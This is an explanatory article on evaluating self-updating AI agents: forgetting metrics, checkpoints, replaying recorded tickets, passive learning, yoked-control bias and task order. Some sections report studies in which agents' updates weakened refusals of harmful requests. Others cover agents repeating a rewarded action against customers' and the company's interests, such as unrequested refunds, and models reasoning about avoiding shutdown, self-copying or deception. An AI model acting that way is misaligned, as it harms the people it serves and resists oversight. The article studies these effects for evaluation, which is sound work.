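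AHE did not always recover. When Zheng and colleagues trained it only on Humanity's Last Exam, the snapshot after the third pass solved 47.3% of the held-out tasks from the usual sources, but the final snapshot solved none of them because of a similar message fault. A developer who has saved the snapshots can return to the one from the third pass.

### Gap, area and loss on earlier tasks

Three scores summarise a series of checkpoints. Let A(t) be the updating agent's probe score after t tasks, and G(t) its gap to the frozen copy on the same probes. The area between the two agents' curves adds up the gap over the whole stream. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the evaluator multiplies the number of tasks by the average of the two gaps:

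Area = Σ (tₘ − tₘ₋₁) × [G(tₘ₋₁) + G(tₘ)] / 2

Dividing the area by the length of the stream gives the average gap. The third score, loss on earlier tasks, needs separate probes for each kind of task k. If the agent stops receiving tasks of kind k at time τₖ and the stream ends at T, then

Lossₖ = max(0, Aₖ(τₖ) − Aₖ(T))

Suppose the shop's agent handles 2,000 tickets in a month. The first 500 are mostly refund disputes, and then the holiday rush brings mostly parcel questions. The probe set has 100 tickets of each kind. In every test, the frozen copy resolves 80% of the parcel probes and 20% of the refund probes, or 50% overall.

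| Tickets handled | Parcel probes | Refund probes | Overall | Gap to frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | 78% | 30% | 54% | +4 |
| 500 | 78% | 40% | 59% | +9 |
| 1,000 | 84% | 32% | 58% | +8 |
| 2,000 | 88% | 24% | 56% | +6 |

The final gap is 6 points. The area is 400 + 1,950 + 4,250 + 7,000 = 13,600, so the average gap over the month is 6.8 points. If the real tickets had the same even mix as the probes, the updating agent would have resolved about 136 more of them than the frozen copy.

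The loss on refunds is 40 − 24 = 16 points. The agent learned to handle refund disputes and then forgot most of what it had learned, although it still does slightly better on them than the frozen copy. The overall gap falls only from 9 to 6 over the same period, because the agent got better at parcels.

Studies define forgetting differently, and the definition can change the result. SEAGym's formula compares the final agent with the starting agent, not with the agent at its best. By that formula the shop's agent forgot nothing, since it scored 20% at the start and 24% at the end. AHE's forgetting on the training tasks is also zero, because its starting agent solved 34 tasks and its final agent solved 43. But the final agent failed four tasks that the starting agent had solved, while solving 13 new ones.

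### Keeping what earlier tasks taught

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026), by Chen, Huang and colleagues from Google DeepMind and Mila, is mainly about forgetting. They gave an agent running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, with fixed weights, tasks in blocks of 50. Each block came from a different group, and the agent wasn't told where one block ended. After every block they froze the agent and tested it on held-out tasks from every group, including those it had not yet worked on, with eight attempts per task.

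ReasoningBank stores lessons, GEPA rewrites the prompt, and Meta-Harness lets a coding agent edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code. Averaged over four streams, the final agent beat the starting agent by 2.5 points with ReasoningBank, 3.7 with GEPA and 1.4 with Meta-Harness.

The clearest case of forgetting comes from two groups of tasks that use the same tools but need opposite habits. In the first group, the user leaves out information and the agent has to ask for it. In the second, the user supplies everything and the scoring penalises needless questions. GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first group during that group's block, but kept only 2.5 of them after the second block. ReasoningBank's gain fell from 12.5 points to 4.5 because its similarity search retrieved lessons from the wrong group. Meta-Harness kept its whole gain on the first group, but ended 2 points below the starting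 agent on the second.

Testing groups before their block begins shows a different kind of harm. In another stream, GEPA first learned from simulated science experiments, and its score on tool-use tasks, which it hadn't met yet, fell 5.5 points below the starting agent's. It later finished 5 points above. Chen, Huang and colleagues call such a drop interference. The shop's agent shows a mild form of it when its parcel score drops from 80% to 78% during the refund period.

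The interference and forgetting measures both count drops in score and ignore rises, so chance alone makes them positive. If an agent forgets nothing, but the difference between two of its test scores varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives 1.2 points of forgetting on average. The drops of 8 and 13 points are much larger than that, but many of the study's smaller ones are not.

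### Repairing a failure and learning from it

An agent may learn to solve the task it just failed without getting better at similar ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of improvement in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They built streams from tasks that the same model had failed in three preliminary attempts. The agent could update itself only after failures, but it was not told whether it had failed. The experiments covered household simulations, customer service, online shopping and web navigation, and the model's weights stayed fixed.

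After each update, the agent retried the failed task once from its starting state, with the new memory or skills in place. The researchers also took checkpoints along the stream and ran them with updates off on a fixed set of unseen tasks. Across three update methods and several models, agents solved some of the failed tasks on retry, but their scores on unseen tasks rose little and sometimes fell. A longer run of 800 household tasks showed the same pattern.

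The recovery rate needs its own control. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task on each try will fail four times in a row about 41% of the time, and it still has a 20% chance of solving the task on the fifth try even if it has learned nothing. A frozen copy that retries the same tasks would show how much of the recovery is luck. Zhao and colleagues include an arm without experience in a later test, but not in their main recovery results.

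In that later test, the lessons failed to transfer partly because many of them were wrong. When Qwen3.5-27B kept lessons with ReasoningBank on customer-service tasks, 53.2% of the reviewed updates gave the wrong cause for the failure. Others overgeneralised, for example by turning "go back before a new search" into a rule to always go back from a results page. With only manually verified lessons, agents recovered slightly more failed tasks in all five configurations, but in four of the five, their final scores on unseen tasks were no better than with no lessons. Even the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task to transfer well.

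Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on unseen tasks. The shop's agent will succeed on many of its tickets, so the failure-only results may understate its improvement.

### How often to test

Testing makes sense only after the agent has changed, so evaluators should measure the interval between tests in updates or tasks instead of days. The main limit on testing more often is the number of runs it takes. In the longest stream of the DeepMind and Mila study, each checkpoint came after a block of 50 tasks, and testing it took 1,600 runs, with eight attempts at each of 200 held-out tasks.

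Saving a state takes much less compute than testing it, so an evaluator can save after every update, test a few of the saved states, and test the ones in between if the score changes sharply. After AHE's collapse, for example, testing the states saved during the fourth pass would show which update caused it. It also helps to test where the stream is known to change, such as at the end of each block of 50 tasks, and to test more often at the start, when agents may change fastest.

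Uneven spacing between checkpoints affects how to average the results. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think. The model's weights changed during training before release, not during use, but the researchers gave every checkpoint the same 76 prompts, as they should when testing an updating agent. The prompts come from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. A second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning associated with goals such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

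The rate of such answers was 25.0% after the model trained on example answers, and 38.2% after preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model then trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The rate peaked at 46.1% at step 200 of this stage, fell to 17.1% at step 1,375, and was 11.8% in the released model.

Eight of the 13 checkpoints taken during reinforcement learning come from the first 350 steps, so the plain average of all 13 mostly describes the early part of the run. That average is 33.2%, which is 8.2 points above the 25.0% at the start. Weighting each stretch between checkpoints by its number of steps, as in the formula for the area, gives 27.5%, only 2.5 points above the start.

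More checkpoints also help tell a trend from a fluke. The rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, so the peak depends on a single checkpoint. The increase over the first stage is better supported, because every checkpoint from the preference training to step 600 was above 30%.

### Scores on the stream and scores on the probes

Without checkpoints, an evaluator might compare the two agents' scores on the stream so far. Chen and colleagues did this in EvoLink-Bench, the benchmark of linked tasks with Reset, Frozen and Evolving conditions. For Adaptive Auto-Harness with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the capability tasks, Evolving scored 4.30 points higher than Frozen after a quarter of the stream, 4.68 points lower after half and 1.23 points higher at the end.

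These are running averages over all tasks so far, so each covers a different set of tasks. If the quarters are of equal size, the updating agent was about 13.7 points behind in the second quarter and 7.1 points ahead in the second half. Its updates may have first hurt and then helped, the tasks in the second quarter may have suited it less, or the change may be due to chance. With GLM-5.3, the ZCode framework went from −3.12 a quarter of the way through to +5.95 at the end, although it had no learner.

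EvoLink-Bench has 144 capability tasks, and 30 of them are probes. Each probe is the last task of its capability, and the agent has not seen it before. Adaptive Auto-Harness was 1.23 points ahead of its frozen copy on all tasks but 13.27 ahead on the probes, so it was about 2 points behind on the 114 practice tasks. ZCode was 5.95 points ahead of its frozen copy on all tasks but 0.18 behind on the probes. An evaluator who looked only at the average over all tasks would have wrongly concluded that ZCode benefited more from its updates.

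EvoLink-Bench's probes are weaker than a separate probe set. Each probe is used only once, at the end of a series of related tasks, so the probes can't measure how an agent's ability changes from one checkpoint to the next. And with 30 probes, a single one can move the average by up to 3.3 points.

The stream score measures how well the agent served its users, including while it was learning, and the probe score measures what it can do now. A shop needs the probe score to decide whether to keep the current version, and both scores to work out what a month of updating was worth.

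### Testing conduct as well as ability

An agent can get better at its job while becoming less safe, and a probe set that measures only ability won't detect this. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents for harmful behaviour before and after they updated their weights, memory, tools or workflows.

In a test of weight updates, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B each trained for 200 steps on coding tasks they had generated themselves. The rate of safe responses to harmful requests, measured every 10 steps, fell gradually in both.

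In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the weights had not changed. The test had no control with an equal amount of unrelated text in the context, so it doesn't show whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long context about coding would have done the same.

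Shao and colleagues also tested a problem closer to the shop's. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked some action to good feedback, then gave the agent a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often repeated the rewarded action against the interests of the customer or the company. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the cases show that memory can cause this behaviour, but not how often it would happen in normal use.

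Updates can improve conduct. OLMo-3's rate of worrying answers fell by more than half over its training. Between the first checkpoint and the released model, 13 of the 76 items stopped producing such answers and three began to. But these results depend on the judge model. A second judge agreed with the first on 68.75% of items on average, and on only 55% at step 200, when the rate of worrying answers peaked.

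If the shop's agent began to give refunds to everyone who complained, its resolution rate would rise, and so would the gap between it and the frozen copy on ordinary probes. The shop can add probes in which a customer asks for a refund they aren't entitled to, and run them on both copies at every checkpoint. It will need many of these probes to detect rare failures. If the frozen copy wrongly pays out in 1% of cases and the updating agent in 3%, 200 probes will produce about two wrong refunds from the frozen copy and six from the updating agent.

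## Feeding both copies the same recorded experience

Probes give both copies identical tasks, but 200 old tickets can't represent everything an agent handles in a month. The shop could instead record a month's tickets and the order database's answers, then replay them in the same order to the updating agent and its frozen copy. In this shared-stream comparison, neither copy can score higher because it had an easier month. The shop could also replay the tickets in a different order to test whether order matters.

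But the log reflects the choices of whoever handled the tickets during recording, who might have been the updating agent, the frozen copy, last year's version or the shop's human staff. Depending on who it was, the measured gap between the two copies can be too large or too small.

### What to record

Anything that reaches the agent from outside can differ on a second run, so the recorder has to store it.

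| What to record | Example in the shop | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | The customer's first message and the agent's instructions that day | The copies work on a different task |
| Tool calls and results | The order number the agent looked up and the entry it got back | The copies read today's database, where the parcel has already arrived |
| User replies | Each customer answer, linked to the message it answers | The evaluator can't tell which answers still make sense |
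| Feedback | Ratings and reopened tickets, with the time each arrived | The updating agent learns from a rating days before it could have seen it |
| Random draws | Seeds, and how far each random sequence had advanced | Tools that fail at random fail on different tickets |
| Timing | Clock times, and the order in which parallel calls finished | A refund that was still allowed is now past its deadline |
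| Versions and settings | The model's exact name and the settings sent to it | A change by the provider looks like an effect of the updates |

Recording takes little time or storage. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, measured 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per recorded call on small test agents. Wrong or missing entries are a bigger problem. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two synthetic financial tasks. The logs showed a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of zero for requests to Anthropic's models, but those requests had not set one. The software had also rewritten some logs with empty lists where the tools' results should have been, so nobody could check the agents' answers against what the agents had read.

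### Playing the recording back

Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to turn an agent's recorded failures into software tests. A developer marks every point where the agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, and the recorder stores the input and output at each point. In full replay, each marked point returns its recorded output, including the model's replies, so the run repeats exactly and costs nothing.

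Full replay, which returns the recorded output at every step, can't compare two agents because neither agent's model runs. Chawla and Koul found a similar problem when testing tools. They recorded six failures, including one where an agent used an order number as the refund amount. Under full replay, their test gave the same verdict on the faulty tool and the repaired one. When they let the tool run on the recorded request, the test distinguished them in all six cases. They used simulated models and wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so the result shows that the method can work but not how many real faults it would catch.

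To compare an updating agent with its frozen copy, the evaluator runs everything inside the agent (model, memory and scaffolding) and takes everything outside it from the log.

Playback needs a rule for matching each call to a recorded result. Chronicle matches by position, so the third call to a tool gets the third recorded result, and replay stops if the number of calls differs. If the log has a lookup of order 17 and then of order 42, and the copy looks them up in reverse, the count is still right, but the copy gets each order's details under the other's number. ActiveGraph, the agent framework that Nakajima (2026) describes in *The Log is the Agent*, matches by the tool's name and exact arguments. Reordering then does no harm, but an agent that checks an order before and after a refund makes two identical requests that should get different results. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging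 groups of agents, requires both position and content to match. This rule is the safest, but replay will also fail soonest under it if the agent's behavior has changed.

Before comparing the agents, the evaluator should check that playback reproduces the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using an environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed program so that only the environment could vary, then saved 24 states and restored each one five times with the same seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the copies started the random sequence from the beginning, while the original run was already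 partway through it. After Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched.

An evaluator would have missed the error by comparing the restored copies only with one another, or by looking only at final grades, which were the same in every condition. If a hosted model can't repeat a run exactly, the evaluator can replay the log several times to the agent that recorded it and check that the agent's average score matches its live score.

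### When the agent makes a call that the log does not contain

Suppose the frozen copy produced the log and never looked at the courier's tracking page. The updating agent has since learned to check that page before offering a refund. When the updating agent requests the page during replay, the log has no recorded response to return.

Agents can depart from their recorded logs even when they have learned nothing. In one of Khatchadourian's tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model he ran locally, kept the same order of calls across eight trials on 94% of the cases. The frozen copy will therefore depart from its own log too, and how often depends on the model.

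The evaluator can stop the run at the missing call, simulate the reply or make the call for real.

Stopping the replay at the first difference from the log, as ActiveGraph's strict mode does, keeps invented data out of the comparison. But dropping the stopped tickets removes the ones where the updates changed the agent's behavior. Suppose the updating agent checks the tracking page, a step missing from the log, on 200 of 1,000 tickets and resolves 80% of those, while the frozen copy resolves 50%. Both resolve 50% of the other 800, so the true gap is 6 points. Dropping the 200 tickets makes the measured gap zero, and counting them as failures for the updating agent makes it −10 points.

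To simulate a reply, the evaluator asks a language model to write what the tool would probably have returned. *Firefly* (2026) describes a simulator that returns the stored result when a request exactly matches a recorded one. If the request differs only in a minor detail, such as the file format, a model writes a reply based on similar recorded replies. If nothing similar exists, the agent gets an error. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, bases each simulated reply on the eight most similar recorded calls. It stores the simulated replies in a separate file, so the main log contains only real ones.

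Simulated tool replies make scoring less accurate. In *Gecko* (2026), a model that judges success correctly identified 96.7% of successful runs when the agent's tools were real and 91.3% when they were simulated. It identified 87.5% of failures in both cases. If the updating agent makes more unrecorded calls than the frozen copy, this loss of accuracy mostly affects the updating agent and shrinks the gap between their scores.

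A real call returns current information, which may have changed since the recording. The tracking page, for example, may now show the parcel as delivered. A real call can also affect the world, for example by paying a customer twice. Evaluators sometimes make real calls by accident. The recording tool in *NovaFabric* (2026) had a replay mode that returned stored model replies but sent tool calls to the live environment. In one test, the replayed program tried to connect to the real server from the original run. Only two of ten replayed runs finished. A later description of the tool, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), describes this mode as returning some stored tool results too.

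These options can be combined. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark on how models handle tool errors, uses the stored reply if there is one, otherwise the live tool, and a simulator if the live tool fails. For the shop, a copy of the database saved at the time of each ticket would be better than the live one, and any refunds should go to a sandbox. Whichever options are used, the evaluator should count the calls that have no stored reply separately for each copy.

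### Learning from experience another agent generated

If the updating agent also learns from the replayed log, it is a passive learner, because it learns from the results of another agent's choices.

In the classic 1963 experiment on passive learning, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked freely, and a mechanism moved the other along with it, so both saw much the same things. According to *Rediscovering Richard Held*, the active kittens could later tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that kittens need to move on their own to develop this skill. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* gives another possible reading, in which the passive kittens saw just as well but never had the chance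 to connect what they saw with how to move.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the same arrangement for game-playing agents. Their agent is a neural network that estimates how many points it can expect after each possible move. It usually picks the move with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. In their tandem design, two such networks start with different random weights. Only one, the active network, plays, but both train on the same data in the same order.

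In tests on 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn the games well from the same data that was enough for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different moves in over 75% of the states that the active agent visited, on average. They mostly agreed on the value of the moves the active agent usually made, but agreed less on the value of other moves. In about 12 of the games, the passive network increasingly overestimated some values during training.

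Suppose moving left is worth 10 points in some position and firing is worth 4, but one network wrongly values firing at 11. If the active network has this error, the active agent fires, gets 4 points and corrects its estimate. If the passive network has it, the active agent keeps moving left, and the log contains almost no examples of firing that could correct the error. The passive agent then fires when it plays from that position.

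The forked tandem design is closer to the shop's situation. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of its usual time, then split it into two identical copies. They froze the active copy, which kept playing, and trained the passive copy on the frozen copy's games. The shop would do the same if the frozen copy answered customers while the updating copy learned from the log. The passive copy's score fell rapidly after the split in all but the easiest games, even though it started out playing nearly as well as possible. An agent of this kind can keep improving when it learns from its own games, so the gap alone doesn't show that updating harms the agent.

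Ostrovski and colleagues then looked for the cause. This kind of network learns partly from its own earlier estimates, so errors can compound. When they trained the passive network on the active one's estimates instead, its overestimates disappeared but most of the performance gap remained. The training data had a larger effect. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active one made more random moves, because the log then covered more of the alternative moves. A larger store of past games mostly delayed the decline.

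Training the passive network more on the same data made it worse. In *Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning Evaluation Methodologies*, Sujit, Braga and colleagues (2022) fed recorded data to learners gradually and also found that more updates led to overfitting, while one update per new record generally worked well. Most methods came within 90% of their final performance after half the data, which a single test at the end would not show.

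The difference between the two agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. But an agent that generates half its data no longer learns from the same experience as its copy, and it needs an environment to act in.

### Does this apply to language models?

The 2021 tandem result may be weaker for language-model agents. The Atari agents pick the move with the highest estimated value, so one overestimate can change what they do. A language model starts with broad training, and many update methods only make it more or less likely to repeat actions in the data. It can still have a milder form of the problem, because another agent's transcripts don't show how to recover from mistakes that only the learner makes.

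Learning from another model's work helped in the web-browsing test in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, but that test doesn't show whether the model would have gained more from its own runs. Cursor's Composer instead learns from its own recent behaviour. Neither case pairs an active language model with a passive one, so neither measures how much a model loses by learning passively.

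The problem takes another form for an agent that updates its memory. If the frozen copy often forgot to ask for an order number, the lesson from its log will be to ask for one, which is useless to an agent that already does. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, even correct lessons from an agent's own failures transferred poorly. Lessons from another agent's attempts could well transfer worse.

The evaluator can measure how passive the learner has become by asking the updating agent, at each recorded step, what it would do next and counting how often its answer differs from the logged action. The frozen copy takes the same test, because some disagreement is only chance. If the updating agent disagrees with the log much more often than the frozen copy does, it is learning from actions it would no longer take.

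### Help that arrives at the wrong time

Identical inputs can favour one copy even when neither learns from the log. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1960s in debates about the yoked control. In this design, one subject's behaviour determines what happens to it, and its partner gets the same events at the same times whatever the partner does.

*Bias in Avoidance-Yoked Eyelid Conditioning Comparisons* (Cormier, 1974) describes a typical case, a 1961 experiment by Moore and Gormezano. People heard or saw a signal and then got a puff of air in the eye unless they blinked in time. Each had a yoked partner who got a puff whenever they did, whether or not the partner blinked. The first group learned to blink more reliably than their partners, apparently because their blinking could prevent the puff.

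In 1964, the psychologist Russell Church objected that the design favours the subjects in control. A subject who can avoid the puff gets one only after failing to blink, which may be when another puff is useful. The partner gets a puff at the same moment, whether or not it is useful to the partner then. Cormier tested the objection in three experiments with 228 rabbits, using several ways of matching and pairing them, and concluded that this bias caused the difference between the groups. Psychologists disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and some critics concluded that no change to the design could remove it.

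The same bias can appear between two identical software agents. Suppose the shop's agent gets stuck on 40% of its tickets and asks a supervisor for a hint each time. When it is stuck, a hint raises its chance of resolving the ticket from 20% to 80%. When it isn't stuck, it resolves 90% of tickets with or without a hint. The evaluator records a month of its work and replays it to an exact copy, which gets the same hints on the same tickets. Neither agent updates. Suppose also that the copy gets stuck on a random 40% of tickets, regardless of where the original did.

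| Who is stuck | Share of tickets | Hint in the log | Original resolves | Copy resolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16% | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Only the original | 24% | Yes | 80% | 90% |
| Only the copy | 24% | No | 90% | 20% |
| Neither | 36% | No | 90% | 90% |

The original resolves 86% of its tickets and the copy 71.6%, a gap of 14.4 points, even though they are the same agent and got the same number of hints. If the original were an updating agent and the copy its frozen twin, the evaluator would attribute that gap to the updates.

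Some real tickets are harder than others for both copies, which reduces the bias. If the copy gets stuck on 70% of the tickets where the original gets stuck, the gap falls to 7.2 points. It reaches zero only if both always get stuck on the same tickets. Starting from identical copies removes the differences between individuals that psychologists face, but not the variation from one run to the next.

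The bias favours whichever copy produced the log, so the evaluator can check for it by swapping roles. If the frozen copy records the month and the updating agent gets the replay, the gap in this example becomes −14.4 points. The average of the two gaps is zero, which is correct for identical agents. The evaluator can also have both copies replay a log from last year's version. Both would then resolve 71.6% of the tickets, which gives the correct gap of zero but underestimates how well either would do in live use.

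A yoked control can also hide a real effect. In *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues (2024) had 62 medical students play a game about emergency patients. The game adjusted its help to the performance of one student in each pair and gave the other student the same help. The researchers found no difference between the groups. But the copied help happened to suit the second student in 64.9% of the scenarios, and an exploratory analysis suggested that suitable help made students faster and reduced their mental load.

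Recorded feedback raises a related problem because it doesn't depend on what the agent does. In some experiments, researchers reward pigeons for varying their behaviour, while yoked pigeons get the same rewards whatever they do. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* argues that this controls for how often and how late rewards arrive. It doesn't control for the effect of withholding a reward after a repeated response, because the yoked pigeons can repeat themselves and still be rewarded. Similarly, an updating agent that receives a recorded five-star rating after a bad reply will learn that the reply was good.

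### When a shared stream gives a sound comparison

A shared stream works best with outside inputs, as when an agent sorts incoming messages or answers questions from documents. The shop can get close to this by cutting each ticket after the first reply, provided the agent can look up everything it needs in a saved copy of the database. For longer tasks, the comparison is sound under these conditions:

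- Playback is accurate. The agent that produced the log gets the same tool results when the evaluator replays it, and about the same average score as it got live.
- Few tickets involve missing calls. If these affect 20% of the updating agent's tickets, as in the tracking-page example, its score could lie anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how those tickets would have ended. If they affect 2%, the range is only 2 points.
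- Neither copy produced the log, or the evaluator has swapped the roles and the gap keeps its sign.
- The updating agent learns partly from its own actions, or from material that its actions don't affect, such as a new returns policy.
- The score depends on what each copy did. A customer's rating applies to the reply that the customer read, so it can't score a different reply without a statistical correction.

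## Replaying the experience in a different order

In the recorded month, the shop's agent handled refund disputes before holiday parcel questions, and by the end it had lost most of what it had learned about refunds. If the same 2,000 tickets had been well mixed, refund disputes would have continued until the last day, and the agent might have finished better at them. An evaluator can test this by replaying the tickets in other orders. Because the tickets stay the same, a consistent difference between the final agents comes from the order.

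The gap an evaluator measures with the tickets in one order may hold only for that order, and next month's tickets will come in a different one. If the gap varies a lot between orders, a single replay is weak evidence about whether the shop should leave updating on.

An evaluator can reorder an agent's experience in two ways. The first is to feed the agent stored transcripts in a new sequence and let it update without acting. Every order then has the same content, but the agent learns passively, with the problems that brings. The second is to have the agent attempt every task again in the new sequence. It then brings different lessons to each task, so its attempts differ, and the new order also changes the content of its experience. This is closer to what a deployed agent goes through, and all the studies below use this method.

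### Running the test

1. **Restore the starting checkpoint**, agent and environment together.
2. **Choose the orders in advance.** Keep the recorded order and add several random ones. If a particular sequence seems risky, such as the hardest tickets first, add it on purpose.
3. **Run the whole stream with updates on.** Each run begins from the same checkpoint, and nothing carries over from one order to the next.
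4. **Test the final agent** on the same probe set, with updates off.
5. **Repeat each order with several seeds**, because two runs in the same order also end up with different scores.

A control that carries nothing from one task to the next needs testing in only one order, but a frozen copy that can still save files to its workspace accumulates them across tasks, so it has to be tested in every order, like the self-updating agent.

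Probe scores matter here because the score on the stream can depend on order even when the final agent doesn't. Suppose the agent learns something from one ticket in a month of 1,000 that raises its success rate on every later ticket by 10 points. The monthly average rises by 9 points if that ticket comes 100th, because 900 tickets follow it, but by only 1 point if it comes 900th. The final agent is equally good in both cases. The studies below score the stream, so the differences they report reflect both how good the agent became and how early it improved.

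### Which items can move

In many benchmarks each task starts in its own fresh environment, so the tasks can run in any order. A month of tickets can't be reordered as freely, because some depend on earlier events. A customer may write on Monday about a missing parcel and on Thursday to say that it has arrived damaged. If the shop announces a new returns policy on the 15th, the tickets that apply it have to come after the announcement. In EvoLink-Bench's knowledge threads, the user's rule has to come before the tasks that use it.

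Constraints like these form a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs of items and lets the other pairs occur in either order. For example, if ticket A must come before B and ticket C before D, only 6 of the 24 possible orders of the four tickets are allowed.

If the tickets fall into separate threads and only the order within each thread must be kept, the evaluator can draw a random allowed order by shuffling all the tickets and then putting each thread's tickets back in their original sequence, in the places that thread received. Every allowed order is then equally likely. The more obvious method, picking repeatedly at random from the tickets whose predecessors have already appeared, favours some orders. Suppose A must precede B, and C is free, so the allowed orders are ABC, ACB and CAB. That method picks C first half the time, so CAB comes up in half the draws instead of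 a third.

When tickets are shuffled, each ticket's feedback has to move with it. If a customer's rating arrived 200 tickets after the reply, it should still arrive about 200 tickets after it, or the agent will learn from it too early. Facts that change over time are harder to handle. A ticket from the 5th can keep its own saved copy of the order database, but after shuffling, the agent may already have learned a new returns policy when it reaches a customer who is still under the old one. Shuffling tickets only within the periods between such changes is safer.

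Induced inputs can't be moved separately from the agent behavior that caused them. If a customer complains about a refused refund, putting the complaint before the refusal creates a history that no agent could have had. Some induced inputs are harder to spot. Suppose customers bring more refund disputes late in the month because the agent has become good at handling them. Each ticket looks like an ordinary first message, but moving these tickets to the first week gives the inexperienced agent customers that only its later self attracted. The evaluator can leave such tickets in place and shuffle the rest, or give each copy its own customers, who respond to how that copy behaves.

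### The curriculum hidden in task numbers

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that order matters. It re-tested two memory methods on web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini with fixed weights. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) writes a short workflow after a successful task and keeps all its workflows in the model's context. ReasoningBank draws lessons from failures as well as successes. The control had no memory, so it was in effect a reset copy.

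Earlier studies ran these benchmarks in order of task number. Ye and colleagues plotted the no-memory agent's success rate in that order, averaged over a moving window of 30 tasks. In two of the three sets of tasks they plotted, the success rate began at around 75% and dropped below 40% after task number 150. This agent can't learn or forget, so the drop shows that the later tasks are harder. The benchmark builders probably wrote simple tasks first and harder ones later. A memory method run in this order can therefore fill its memory with lessons from easy successes before it reaches the hard tasks.

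The researchers then tried two random orders on WebArena, which has 812 tasks, and VisualWebArena, which has 910 tasks that also involve images. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Benchmark | Method | No memory | Numbered order | Shuffle 1 | Shuffle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | AWM | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena | ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
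| VisualWebArena | AWM | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena | ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena in the numbered order and lost 4 to 5 points in the shuffled orders. The largest difference between orders was on the 180 tasks that use GitLab, a site for managing code. There it scored 59.3% in the numbered order and about 46% in both shuffles, compared with 53.9% without memory. On VisualWebArena it kept its small gain in every order.

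Two other models showed a weaker version of the same pattern on WebArena. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank raised the score from 49.0% to 51.0% in the numbered order and lowered it to 48.0% in a shuffled order. With GPT-OSS-120B, ReasoningBank made almost no difference in the numbered order (40.5% against 40.6%), and the score was 37.0% in the shuffled order.

When Ye and colleagues read the stored memories, they found many lessons that sounded sensible but didn't apply. Some recommended using an API, although the agent could only use a browser. Others recommended asking the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so the agent could end up waiting until its time ran out. When one shopper asked for something to relieve teeth grinding, the agent gave dental advice instead of finding a mouth guard on the site. It then stored a lesson about collecting a patient's details before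 giving medical guidance.

They suspected that the model writing the memories knew too little about the tasks and the environment, so they gave it the grading rules, the browser's error messages and an instruction to avoid strategies that the environment doesn't support. This raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in the first shuffle and 1.1 in the second, and left its score in the numbered order about the same. Both shuffled scores were still below the no-memory agent's, so bad lessons caused by this lack of knowledge account for only part of the loss.

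The experiment also doesn't show that difficulty is what makes the numbered order better. The numbered order might help because it keeps similar tasks close together, and a shuffle would separate them. Sorting the tasks by the no-memory agent's success rate, once from easy to hard and once from hard to easy, would test the effect of difficulty directly.

### How far apart identical runs end up

The same study measured how much scores vary by chance alone. Even when the agent had no memory, its best and worst of three runs on the GitLab tasks were 4.4 points apart. Over all of WebArena, the no-memory agent solved 65.4% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 43.3% in all three, so its result on about one task in five depended on chance.

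Memory can amplify this luck by carrying it into later tasks. On WebArena's map tasks, the directions page sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated the straight-line distance from the coordinates instead. The grader sometimes accepted the result, and the agent then stored the method. The earlier it stored the method, the more often it used it afterwards. With ReasoningBank, the best and worst runs on the map tasks were 8.3 points apart, compared with 2.8 without memory.

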